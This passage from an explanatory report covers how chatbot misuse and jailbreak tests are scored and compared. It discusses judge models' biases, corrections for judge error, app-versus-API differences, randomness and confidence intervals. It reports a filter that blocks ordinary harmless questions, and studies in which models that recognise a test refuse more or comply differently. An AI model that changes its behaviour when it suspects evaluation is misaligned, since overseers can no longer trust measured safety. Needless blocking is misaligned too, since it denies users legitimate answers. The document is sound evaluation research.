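A single evaluator holds every chatbot to the same standard, but that standard may favour one of them. The bookshop chatbot's attack success rate was 15% under a lenient judge, who counted only plain disclosures, and 23% under a strict one, who also counted near-disclosures. If a rival bookshop's chatbot named the culprit in 20 of 100 runs and never came close in the rest, both judges would give it 20%. They would then rank the two chatbots in opposite orders, even though each judge scored consistently.

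The judge's standard may also change over time. If the judge was strict in spring and lenient in autumn, the first chatbot would appear to improve from 23% to 15% even if its answers were identical. This is a real concern in a test that lasts for months, because people get used to alarming material. The judge can check for it by rescoring a batch of the spring answers in autumn without looking at the old scores.

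Relying on one evaluator also hides the doubtful cases. When two people score the same answers, their disagreements show which answers the rubric doesn't settle, and the testers can discuss those and clarify the rubric. When one person scores them, readers of the published table can't tell which decisions were difficult. That person may also know which company's chatbot produced each answer, or may lack the knowledge to tell a workable answer from nonsense.

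Most of this takes little effort to fix. Somebody can remove the product names and shuffle the answers before the judge sees them, and a second person can score a random sample of perhaps 100. If their scores agree well, the first judge can reasonably score the rest alone. Answers about explosives or medication still need an expert judge.

### One model as the only judge

Model judges cost very little. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen attacks on their full prompt set in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. A model can also score every turn of every conversation, which few human judges would agree to do.

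The wording of the judge's instructions affects the results, though. In Zhang's experiment, six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once, and the judge scored those answers under 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every version, but models with closer rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed places in the ranking.

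Most of that movement probably came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. A test about weapons or hacking might therefore vary much less than the overall range suggests. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was right.

Using one judge for every product, as the McGill audit did, doesn't stop that judge from favouring a certain style of answer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers, half of them harmful according to people, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report or a story. A human annotator labelled the new versions, and the labels matched the originals almost perfectly. The share of harmful answers that each judge missed changed as follows when the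 answers became stories:

| Judge | Original answers missed | Stories missed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier's increase amounts to 12 of the 50 harmful answers, so its exact size is uncertain. But a chatbot that often presents its help as a story would look safer under three of these four judges. In a harsher test, Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after the harmful answers. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, then missed every harmful one.

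Apologies have a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judge models two copies of the same answer, one of which began with an apology, and asked which was safer. A reliable judge would call it a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology, while Command R tended to choose the one without it. When the judges compared answers from two different chatbots, adding apologies to one chatbot's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

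These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The larger judges agreed with people more often than the smaller ones did, but they weren't reliably better at ignoring apologies and other irrelevant details, a finding that seems likely to last. So a tester who picks a judge by its agreement with human labels may still get one that style can mislead. Overall agreement with people was only 62% to 71%, and every judge scored below 60% on self-harm, the subject of many newspaper tests.

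Testers may not be able to correct such habits by rewriting the rubric. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judge models and found that they seldom change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differs from their existing assumptions. This is a problem for a regulator who wants to apply a national law. It would also be a problem for the bookshop, because a judge model that treats gardeners as harmless might mark the ending as harmless regardless of its instructions.

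Language may also bias a judge model's scores. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that developers mostly train and check judge models on English. In the McGill audit, attacks on Gemini's API succeeded in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones. Without the judge's error rate in each language, it is hard to know how much of that gap comes from Gemini itself. With the same judge, the gap for ChatGPT's API was much smaller (67% in English and 57% in French), so the judge probably doesn't explain all of Gemini's gap.

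Using several judge models helps somewhat. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from a panel of three, chosen partly because two of them had opposite biases, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected its judgments. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the average of several judges' scores still did not clearly match human ratings.

### How accurate are model judges?

Published accuracy figures vary so widely that they seem to contradict each other. The HarmBench classifier is a good example because several studies have tested it. One of them, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), compared six automated judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled.

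| Study | Answers judged | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mu | 400 answers, including refusals | 88% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 answers, half of them harmful | 83% |
| Eiras and colleagues | The same answers, rewritten as stories | 75% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Answers to direct requests that another judge had flagged | 45% to 58%, depending on the model that answered |

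The choice of answers explains much of the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, but only for answers that a first judge had marked as harmful. This avoided paying people to read thousands of obvious refusals. It also removed the easy cases, so the "coin flip" in the title describes how model judges perform on doubtful answers, not on all answers. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or about 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.

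In Mu's comparison, judges that divided the task into parts did best. The top scorer, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with people on 92% of the 400 answers, and StrongREJECT came second with 89.5%. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which gives a single overall verdict, did worst on most measures. The team that developed JADES also built the 400-answer set, which may have favoured JADES, but it came first on the other set too.

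That second set shows how accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. It has 330 answers with no outright refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with these labels on 85.5% of the answers, but a judge that called every answer a failure would have agreed on 78%. The JailbreakBench judge's published rates imply that it correctly flagged 55 answers, wrongly flagged 30 and missed 18 successes. The measured success rate would be 85/330, or 26%, which is close to the true 22% because the errors nearly cancel, even though over a third of the flagged answers are wrong.

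### How judge errors distort a success rate

The errors won't always cancel, and they may cancel for one product but not for another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two equally unsafe systems and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Their figures work out like this for 100 answers from each system:

| | System A | System B |
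|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B appears 14 points worse than System A, although the only difference is how well the judge classifies their answers. This can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems, because accuracy combines two kinds of error. The judge misses more of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones.

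Let *r* be the true rate, *m* the share of harmful answers that the judge misses (its false negative rate), and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags (its false positive rate). Then

measured rate = *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

False positives distort the measured failure rate most when a chatbot rarely fails. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers and flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%. That is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are harmless.

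False positives also build up when a single flagged answer is enough for a run to count as a success. A McGill run could last 20 turns, and the judge scored each answer. If the judge wrongly scored 1% of harmless answers above the threshold, independently each time, a chatbot that never gave harmful help would still fail 18% of its 20-turn runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). This didn't happen with Claude's API. In 59 of its 60 runs, all 20 answers stayed below the threshold, so the judge produced at most one false positive in nearly 1,200 answers. The judge might have been less reliable on Gemini's or ChatGPT's answers, but readers can't check this in the same way because so many of those runs succeeded.

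A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rates of some attacks more than others. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts at each request, which gives the judge thousands of chances to wrongly record a success. In the paper's main example, this method had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

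### Correcting the rate with a human-checked sample

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*r* = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

For System A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.24 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for System B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.5. The correction works only with error rates for the product being tested, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's performance separately for each product. Applying System A's error rates to System B's results would give 73%, which is further from 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

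Checking a random sample of a model judge's decisions is usually easier. For example, the judge might score 1,000 answers from one chatbot and flag 300.

1. People read 100 of the flagged answers, without seeing the judge's scores, and find that 70 are harmful.
2. They read 100 of the 700 unflagged answers and find that five are harmful.
3. The corrected rate is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.245, or 24.5% instead of 30%.

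With samples of this size, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Slightly more than half of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers, where each mistake that people find represents seven in the full set. Testers are often tempted to skip those answers because reading refusals is dull. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its rates using only flagged answers, which would give 21% in this example. This removes the false alarms but leaves out every harmful answer the judge missed.

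The people who check the sample will also make mistakes, so it is better to have two or three of them and report how well they agreed. The correction also can't fix a poor rubric. If the human judges are also told to ignore accuracy, the corrected rate will still include confident but wrong answers as successes.

Steel and colleagues had human editors review many of the judged transcripts and report that errors were rare, but they don't give an error rate. A fuller check would have been affordable. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for five ratings on each of 1,361 answers, or about 37 cents per rating. At that price, three people could each rate 100 answers from each of the seven McGill systems for about $770. That is far more than the audit's $42 in API fees, but the ratings would show whether the judge was as reliable on Gemini's answers as on Claude's.

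## The public app and the API as different test targets

A company's chatbot can answer differently in its public app and through its API, so even perfectly scored results from one may not apply to the other. In the McGill audit, Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both ways. They found one large gap between the app and the API but couldn't say what caused it.

### Why the two routes differ

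If a tester sends the bookshop's questions to the underlying model through its maker's API, the model will probably name the gardener at once, because the request doesn't include the shop's instruction never to name a culprit. The tester learns something about the model but almost nothing about the shop's chatbot.

Apps usually also have more filters, though an API rarely provides the model with no filters at all. Steel and colleagues note that Google runs a child-safety classifier on its Gemini API, while OpenAI offers moderation to developers as a separate service. The same filter can also lead to different results in the app and the API. For example, when a filter flags a request to Claude Fable, Opus can answer it in the app, while the API can only block it.

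A tester using the API specifies the model, but in an app the company may choose it and may change it during a conversation. In the audit, ChatGPT sometimes started conversations on its flagship model and then switched to a smaller one.

The tester's account can also affect the results. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day it is active and how the person uses it. If the estimate is "under 18" or uncertain, the account gets restricted teen settings. A new account provides very little evidence of the user's age, so a tester who uses one may get the teen settings when trying to test the adult product.

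Most apps also store details from earlier conversations, whereas an API request carries no history unless the developer includes it. Memory features also vary by region. Meta AI gives Canadian and American accounts the same ones but restricts them for European accounts. Location seems to affect answers more generally. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 12 locations and 13 languages, and found substantial geographic variation in how the models handled sensitive questions.

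### What a tester can control and record

| | Public app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company picks it, and a label may show which one answered | The tester names it, sometimes as a dated snapshot |
| Hidden instructions | Present, but the tester can't see them | The tester writes them or leaves them out |
| Filters | The full set | Whatever the company leaves on |
| Memory | The tester can often turn it off, but not always | None, unless the tester sends earlier messages |
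| Randomness settings | Fixed by the company | Often adjustable |
| Record | Visible text, notices and blocks | Full text, settings and error messages |

To compare the app and the API fairly, a tester has to hold many other conditions constant. Wang and colleagues did this for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They turned off memory, opened a new browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question, and used the same subscription for all of a company's accounts. For each question, their program waited until every session was ready, then sent the question to the apps and the APIs within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to happen in between. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so they asked the model not to use it.

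The API versions still scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). None of these tests used misuse prompts, so the figure doesn't directly measure refusals.

Wang and colleagues examined whether testers can imitate an app by adding its hidden instructions to their API requests, using copies of the instructions that circulate publicly. The API's answers became less consistent, which made them more like the app's. But the average accuracy gap between the two, ignoring its direction, only shrank from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy either. The public copies may have been incomplete or old, but outside testers have nothing better, so for now they have to test the app itself.

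### The McGill comparison

| Product | Model through the API | API success rate | Model in the app | App success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.3-chat | 62% | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) | 38% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash-Lite (40%) | 67% |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5 | 2% | Haiku 4.5 | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | – | Unknown | 5% |

In the first row, ChatGPT failed in 62% of runs through the API and 38% in the app, but the app's safeguards may not explain the difference. The app mostly served GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model that the audit never tested through the API. The safeguards made no difference to the failure rate if this model would have failed in 38% of runs without them, but they halved it if the model would have failed in 76%. Being less capable might even help a smaller model on this test, because an attack succeeds only if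 the answer is convincing and specific.

Steel and colleagues chose GPT-5.3-chat because its ability is between those of the app's two models. That is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards. Running the same attacks on GPT-5.3-mini through an API would be a much better test, if OpenAI offers it there.

The audit recorded no outright blocks in ChatGPT's app, so any added protection came from something less visible, such as hidden instructions. Any such protection made little difference for two kinds of harm. Attacks meant to get help with fake intimate images succeeded in all six app runs and all six API runs, and those meant to get messages for bullying a child succeeded in four of six app runs and all six API runs.

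Gemini's app and API rates are too close to distinguish, which suggests that Google's app adds little protection. However, the app used a lighter model in 40% of cases, and a difference between the models could have hidden an effect of the app's safeguards.

The audit used the same named model in the app and the API only for Claude. The attacker succeeded four times through the app and once through the API. If the two routes were equally safe, five successes would split at least this unevenly about 36% of the time, so the result is no reason to think the app is less safe. It suggests that most of the protection comes from the model's own training, because the attacker almost always failed even without the app.

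The API runs went through a broker, OpenRouter, which can pass a request either to the model's developer or to another company that hosts the model. The app runs didn't use a broker, so it could account for part of any gap between the app and API results. Steel and colleagues point out that many independent apps reach models through brokers, which makes this a realistic test of what those apps get from the models. For a comparison with the company's own app, though, it would be cleaner to use the company's own endpoint, as Artificial Analysis does for closed models. A tester who needs a broker could at least send a sample of prompts both through the broker and directly to the company.

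Meta AI's 5% has no matching API figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the model behind the filter is safe. The filter blocked 87% of runs, mostly at harmless opening messages on subjects such as nutrition, immigration policy and everyday chemistry. People with ordinary questions about these subjects may well get blocked too, a drawback that the audit didn't score.

### No constant gap between app and API

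Kirgis and colleagues matched the app and API tests more closely in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour. A third model simulated a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas in 14 scenarios, each lasting 20 turns. For the app, research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two of them graded every answer for behaviour such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or referring the user to outside help.

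With GPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the app, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the app behaved slightly worse than the API, and the gap was much smaller. A tester who had studied only GPT-4o might have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT's app would also make GPT-5 safer. The study has only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and its API requests also went through OpenRouter. It measured how the models treat a user's beliefs, so its results don't show how often either route refuses a misuse prompt.

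Other comparisons find gaps in both directions. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four chatbots 1,000 quarrels, each told once from either side, and counted how often a chatbot told both parties they were right. DeepSeek did so for 43% of the quarrels in its app and 82.3% through its API. On most of the study's measures, however, the apps were more sycophantic. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 gave it an average of 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

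The closest of these studies to a misuse test is *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the group that measured geographic variation. In October 2025, the group sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the app and the API. Some asked for help with violence, while others were legitimate questions about religion or politics. Judges then decided which of the two answers was more "moderated", meaning more filtered or guarded.

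| Judge | Gemini: app stricter / API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter / API stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, working together | 6% / 4% | 3% / 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% / 9% | 18% / 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% / 6% | 78% / 5% |

All three judges found the apps stricter more often than the APIs, but they disagreed widely about how often. The human judges found so few differences that chance could explain the imbalance. Length may explain some of Claude Haiku's result for ChatGPT, because the app's answers were about twice as long as the API's and had more room for warnings that a judge might count as moderation. These results are weak evidence that the apps are somewhat more cautious with openly sensitive questions.

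There is therefore no standard correction that turns an API result into an app result. This affects a lot of published research. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs.

### New accounts, used accounts and memory

Testers like new accounts because no earlier conversation can affect the answers, but most people have used their accounts for months. A long history might lead the app to classify the user as an adult, which would loosen its settings. It could also make a dangerous conversation worse. Steel and colleagues warn that a chatbot that remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks can deepen the teenager's dependence and tailor harmful content to them.

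When test runs share an account, the app's memory can make refusals in later runs more or less likely. If one run is about explosives, the app may store a note about this that makes it more likely to refuse in the next run. If the attacker claims to be a novelist, the stored claim may make a later request look innocent.

Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which avoid most of this carry-over, so their results can't show how memory affects responses. A tester could measure that by running the same prompts in two sets of conversations, half from new accounts and half from accounts with a few weeks of ordinary use. This would be slow, and companies make it hard to create many accounts, but it would show whether results from new accounts apply to regular users.

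### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because the conversation looks like a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked leading models whether transcripts came from evaluations. The models could often tell, and they could also distinguish tests of ability from tests of safety. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they refuse more often during tests.

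In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) looked for a connection between a model's awareness of being tested and its refusals. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the 55 adversarial prompts from FORTRESS that most often led it to mention being tested. They collected 500 answers to each prompt and had another model sort them by what the reasoning said.

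| What the reasoning said about a test | Share of answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its limits | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of some unstated kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, ten percentage points higher than among the answers that didn't mention a test. If recognising a test causes the extra refusals, an evaluation with these prompts would noticeably overstate how safe the model is in ordinary use.

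Some of the difference probably comes from the prompts, though, because blatantly harmful requests are more likely both to look like tests and to be refused. Weighting every prompt equally reduces the gap between "testing its limits" and "nothing" from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted a sentence about being tested into the model's reasoning. This changed how often the model complied, but the paper's results and discussion contradict each other about which kind of sentence made it comply more, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

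The evidence of a causal effect is somewhat better for another model, Kimi K2.5. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) restarted its reasoning from just before and just after a sentence about being tested, and found that the sentence changed how often the model complied. The same method failed on Qwen3-32B because the model made a similar remark again in 66% of restarts from before the sentence. Bharadwaj, summarising the Kimi research, adds that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often. If that continues, some of the apparent safety gains in new models may come from their getting better at spotting tests.

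A model that recognizes a test may also comply more readily with a harmful request because the request appears to have no real-world consequences, as Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*. So a tester can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

A model can recognise a test through either the app or the API, but a bare API request containing a well-known benchmark prompt probably looks less like ordinary use than a conversational message in an app. Testers can make their prompts more realistic. With open-weight models, they can also read the reasoning and report refusal rates separately for answers that mention a test and answers that don't. This method misses cases where the model recognises the test without mentioning it, and apps often show users little or none of the reasoning.

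### Choosing a route

A newspaper that wants to tell parents what ChatGPT says to teenagers should test the app, because an API test can't support a headline about the app, however many prompts it includes. The newspaper should report the subscription, the country, the age on the account, whether memory was on, and which model the app displayed.

The API is better for comparing the training of two models, because the tester can specify each version and send both models the same instructions. It is also the right choice for a start-up building a companion chatbot, because the start-up needs to know how the model behaves before adding its own safeguards. If the start-up will access the model through a broker, it should test through that broker.

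A regulator that wants to know how much protection an app's safeguards add has the hardest job, because it needs to test the same model through both the app and the API, at the same time, and include harmless prompts. Outsiders can arrange most of this, but if the company doesn't offer the app's model through the API, the regulator would have to ask the company for access to test the model separately.

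## Chance variation and whether a test can be repeated

A chatbot may refuse a request in the morning and answer it in the afternoon, even when the tester keeps the prompt, route and account the same. Some of the difference between any two test results is therefore due to chance, and a tester needs to know roughly how much before saying that one product is safer than another.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

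The main reason is that chatbots choose their words partly at random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot, asked for the culprit, has a 90% chance of starting with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of starting with "It". After "Sorry" it will almost certainly refuse, but after "It" it may well continue "was the gardener". According to research that Steel and colleagues cite, safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer, so the opening matters a lot.

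A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they don't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

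Rounding can make a chatbot answer the same prompt differently. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a user's prompt may share a batch with strangers' prompts without the user knowing. These differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied.

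Batching seldom turns a refusal into an answer. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions on three small models. Automated scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety results changed, but a person who reviewed 63 of the apparent changes found that only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a wider comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and more changes were towards refusal than away from it.

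Apps add another source of variation because they may send two identical requests to different models, as happened in the McGill audit. Steel and colleagues suggest that the companies did this to run trials or manage limited computing capacity. A tester who doesn't record which model answered may mistake a difference between models for randomness in a single model.

### How often repeated runs disagree

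In 27% of the McGill audit's 140 combinations of system, target and language, Steel and colleagues report, the three runs disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded. The percentages for each product correspond to these counts:

| Product | Combinations | Runs disagreed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (app and API) | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| ChatGPT (app and API) | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Meta AI (app) | 20 | 2 | 10% |
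| Claude Haiku (app and API) | 40 | 2 | 5% |

Claude's low figure doesn't mean that its answers are less random. If each of three runs has an independent chance *p* of getting help, the chance that they disagree is 3*p*(1 − *p*). This is 75% when *p* is one half but only 14% when *p* is 5%, so runs on a product that nearly always refuses will rarely disagree. Runs can also agree because the product helps every time, as Claude's app did in all three English runs on fake intimate images.

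The audit's attacker model also varied, writing new messages in every run, so Steel and colleagues warn that the 27% reflects both its randomness and the chatbots'. Separating the two would require sending the same messages again. Through an API, a tester could cut off a saved conversation just before an important answer and request that answer 30 times.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 answers.

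On average, the label changed between seeds for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because more of the answers were incoherent. The increase in label changes therefore doesn't mean that the models became more harmful at higher temperatures.

Part of the instability came from the scoring. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also sometimes labeled identical answers differently. For 154 requests, one of the models gave five identical answers at temperature zero, but the judge's labels varied for nine of those requests. This may help explain why Larsen found much more variation at temperature zero than Kadadekar did after human review, though the two studies also used different models and prompts.

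*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) collected 100 answers to each prompt from a small Google model. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A later part of the study tested four models with about 225 prompts, sending each prompt three times at temperature zero. About 82% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures, and a small group of pairs produced most of the failures.

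Broadwater concludes that tests with one to three answers per prompt systematically underestimate the risk. Such tests do undercount the prompts that can produce a failure, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time will usually look safe in three tries. But they don't systematically underestimate the average failure rate. One answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives a noisy estimate of that rate, which is as likely to be too high as too low.

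### What a small number of attempts can show

Suppose a tester sends a misuse prompt 30 times and gets 30 refusals. A chatbot that really failed 5% of the time would still produce this perfect record in about one test out of five (0.95³⁰ = 0.21). A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The simplest textbook formula breaks down here, because it gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses, works better:

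(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 30 attempts, that is 3.84/33.84, or about 11%.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 harmful answers in 3 attempts | 0% to 56% |
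| 0 in 30 | 0% to 11% |
| 0 in 300 | 0% to 1.3% |
| 1 in 60 (Claude API, McGill audit) | 0.3% to 9% |
| 23 in 60 (ChatGPT app) | 27% to 51% |
| 40 in 60 (Gemini app) | 54% to 77% |

The first row applies to any combination in the audit that had three refusals. Steel and colleagues therefore treat results for single combinations as indications and base their main claims on large differences, such as the one between Claude and Gemini.

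Small differences take many more attempts to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a tester needs about 430 independent attempts before the rise and another 430 after it. A newspaper that sends 30 prompts in spring and 30 in autumn will usually miss such a change.

These intervals account only for chance variation. More attempts make them narrower, but Chouldechova and colleagues stress that a statistically significant comparison can still be invalid if the two rates measure different things or the judge makes systematic errors.

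### Why prompts on the same topic count for less

The Wilson formula assumes that attempts are independent. Attempts on the same topic, such as the four responses to each scenario in *Killer Apps*, usually aren't, because a chatbot whose training didn't cover a subject well tends to fail on most prompts about it.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of attempts:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

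Here *m* is the number of attempts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group. Every attempt counts in full if ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single attempt if ρ is 1.

The audit's own figures give a rough value of ρ for ChatGPT:

1. Across the app and the API, 60 of 120 runs succeeded. If every run had been an independent coin toss, three runs would have disagreed in 75% of combinations.
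2. They disagreed in only 35%, which implies a correlation of 1 − 0.35/0.75, or about 0.5.
3. With groups of three, the app's 60 runs are worth 60/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 30 independent ones.
4. The interval for the app's 38% success rate widens from 27–51% to 23–56%.

If English and French runs on the same target are just as closely related, each group has six runs, the effective number of runs drops to 17, and the interval becomes 20–61%.

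The tester needs the wider interval only when generalising from these ten targets to how ChatGPT handles harmful requests overall. Even the wider interval assumes that the ten targets are a fair sample.

A tester who can collect only 1,000 answers could send 1,000 different prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. If repeated answers to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the second plan estimates the overall rate about as precisely as 180 independent answers would. New prompts are therefore usually better for estimating that rate, provided they don't all cover the same few topics. Repeats are better for measuring how often one especially dangerous prompt works.

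### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

Repeated attempts can also change what the success rate means, as when the bookshop's 15% per attempt became 56% over five. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴷ*, so 5% per attempt becomes about 64% over 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). A chatbot that fails 5% of the time but is tested 20 times per request would therefore look worse than one that fails 40% of the time but is tested only once, although it is far safer on any single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this sort of mistake to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

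Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, without any attack technique. Their rubric judge found no harmful answers when the model answered each request once, but it found at least one for 25 of the 50 requests (50%) when the model answered each 100 times. An informal review by hand found harmful answers for about 42% of requests. Some of the 25 may be false alarms, because the judge had 100 chances per request to mislabel a harmless answer.

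In another experiment, the same researchers changed the number of attempts for two attack methods, and the ranking reversed. The first method's success rate rose from 32% to 66% when it got five attempts instead of one. The second method's rate fell from 64% to 16% when it got at most five attempts instead of 25. The researchers also cut the second method's starting points from five to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole change.

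A tester can't safely use the formula to convert between the two kinds of rate, because some prompts work more often than others. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of attempts because one prompt in 20 always works and the others never do. Twenty attempts at each prompt would succeed on only 5% of the prompts, while the formula gives 64%. Most chatbots probably fall between this case and one where every prompt is equally likely to work. Larsen estimates that, among requests that ever got full help, the typical one needed only about two tries, but many other requests never got it in 20. In a public app, the company may also suspend the account before the twentieth attempt, as happened to some of GAO's investigators.

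Nguyen and colleagues recommend a graph that shows how many requests have succeeded after one attempt, two attempts and so on. Readers can then compare two products at the same number of attempts and choose the number that matches their concern, perhaps one attempt for a curious child and 50 for a determined attacker.

### Three ways to repeat a test

People may mean any of three things when they ask whether a test can be repeated. The bookshop's test, with its 100 transcripts and 15% success rate, can illustrate them.

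A second researcher could repeat the analysis by scoring the same 100 transcripts with the same rubric. The result should be very close to 15%, and a large difference would point to an error or an unclear rubric. A model judge may not give exactly the same labels the second time, as Larsen's nine sets of identical answers show. Repeating the analysis does not show what the chatbot would do if somebody asked it again.

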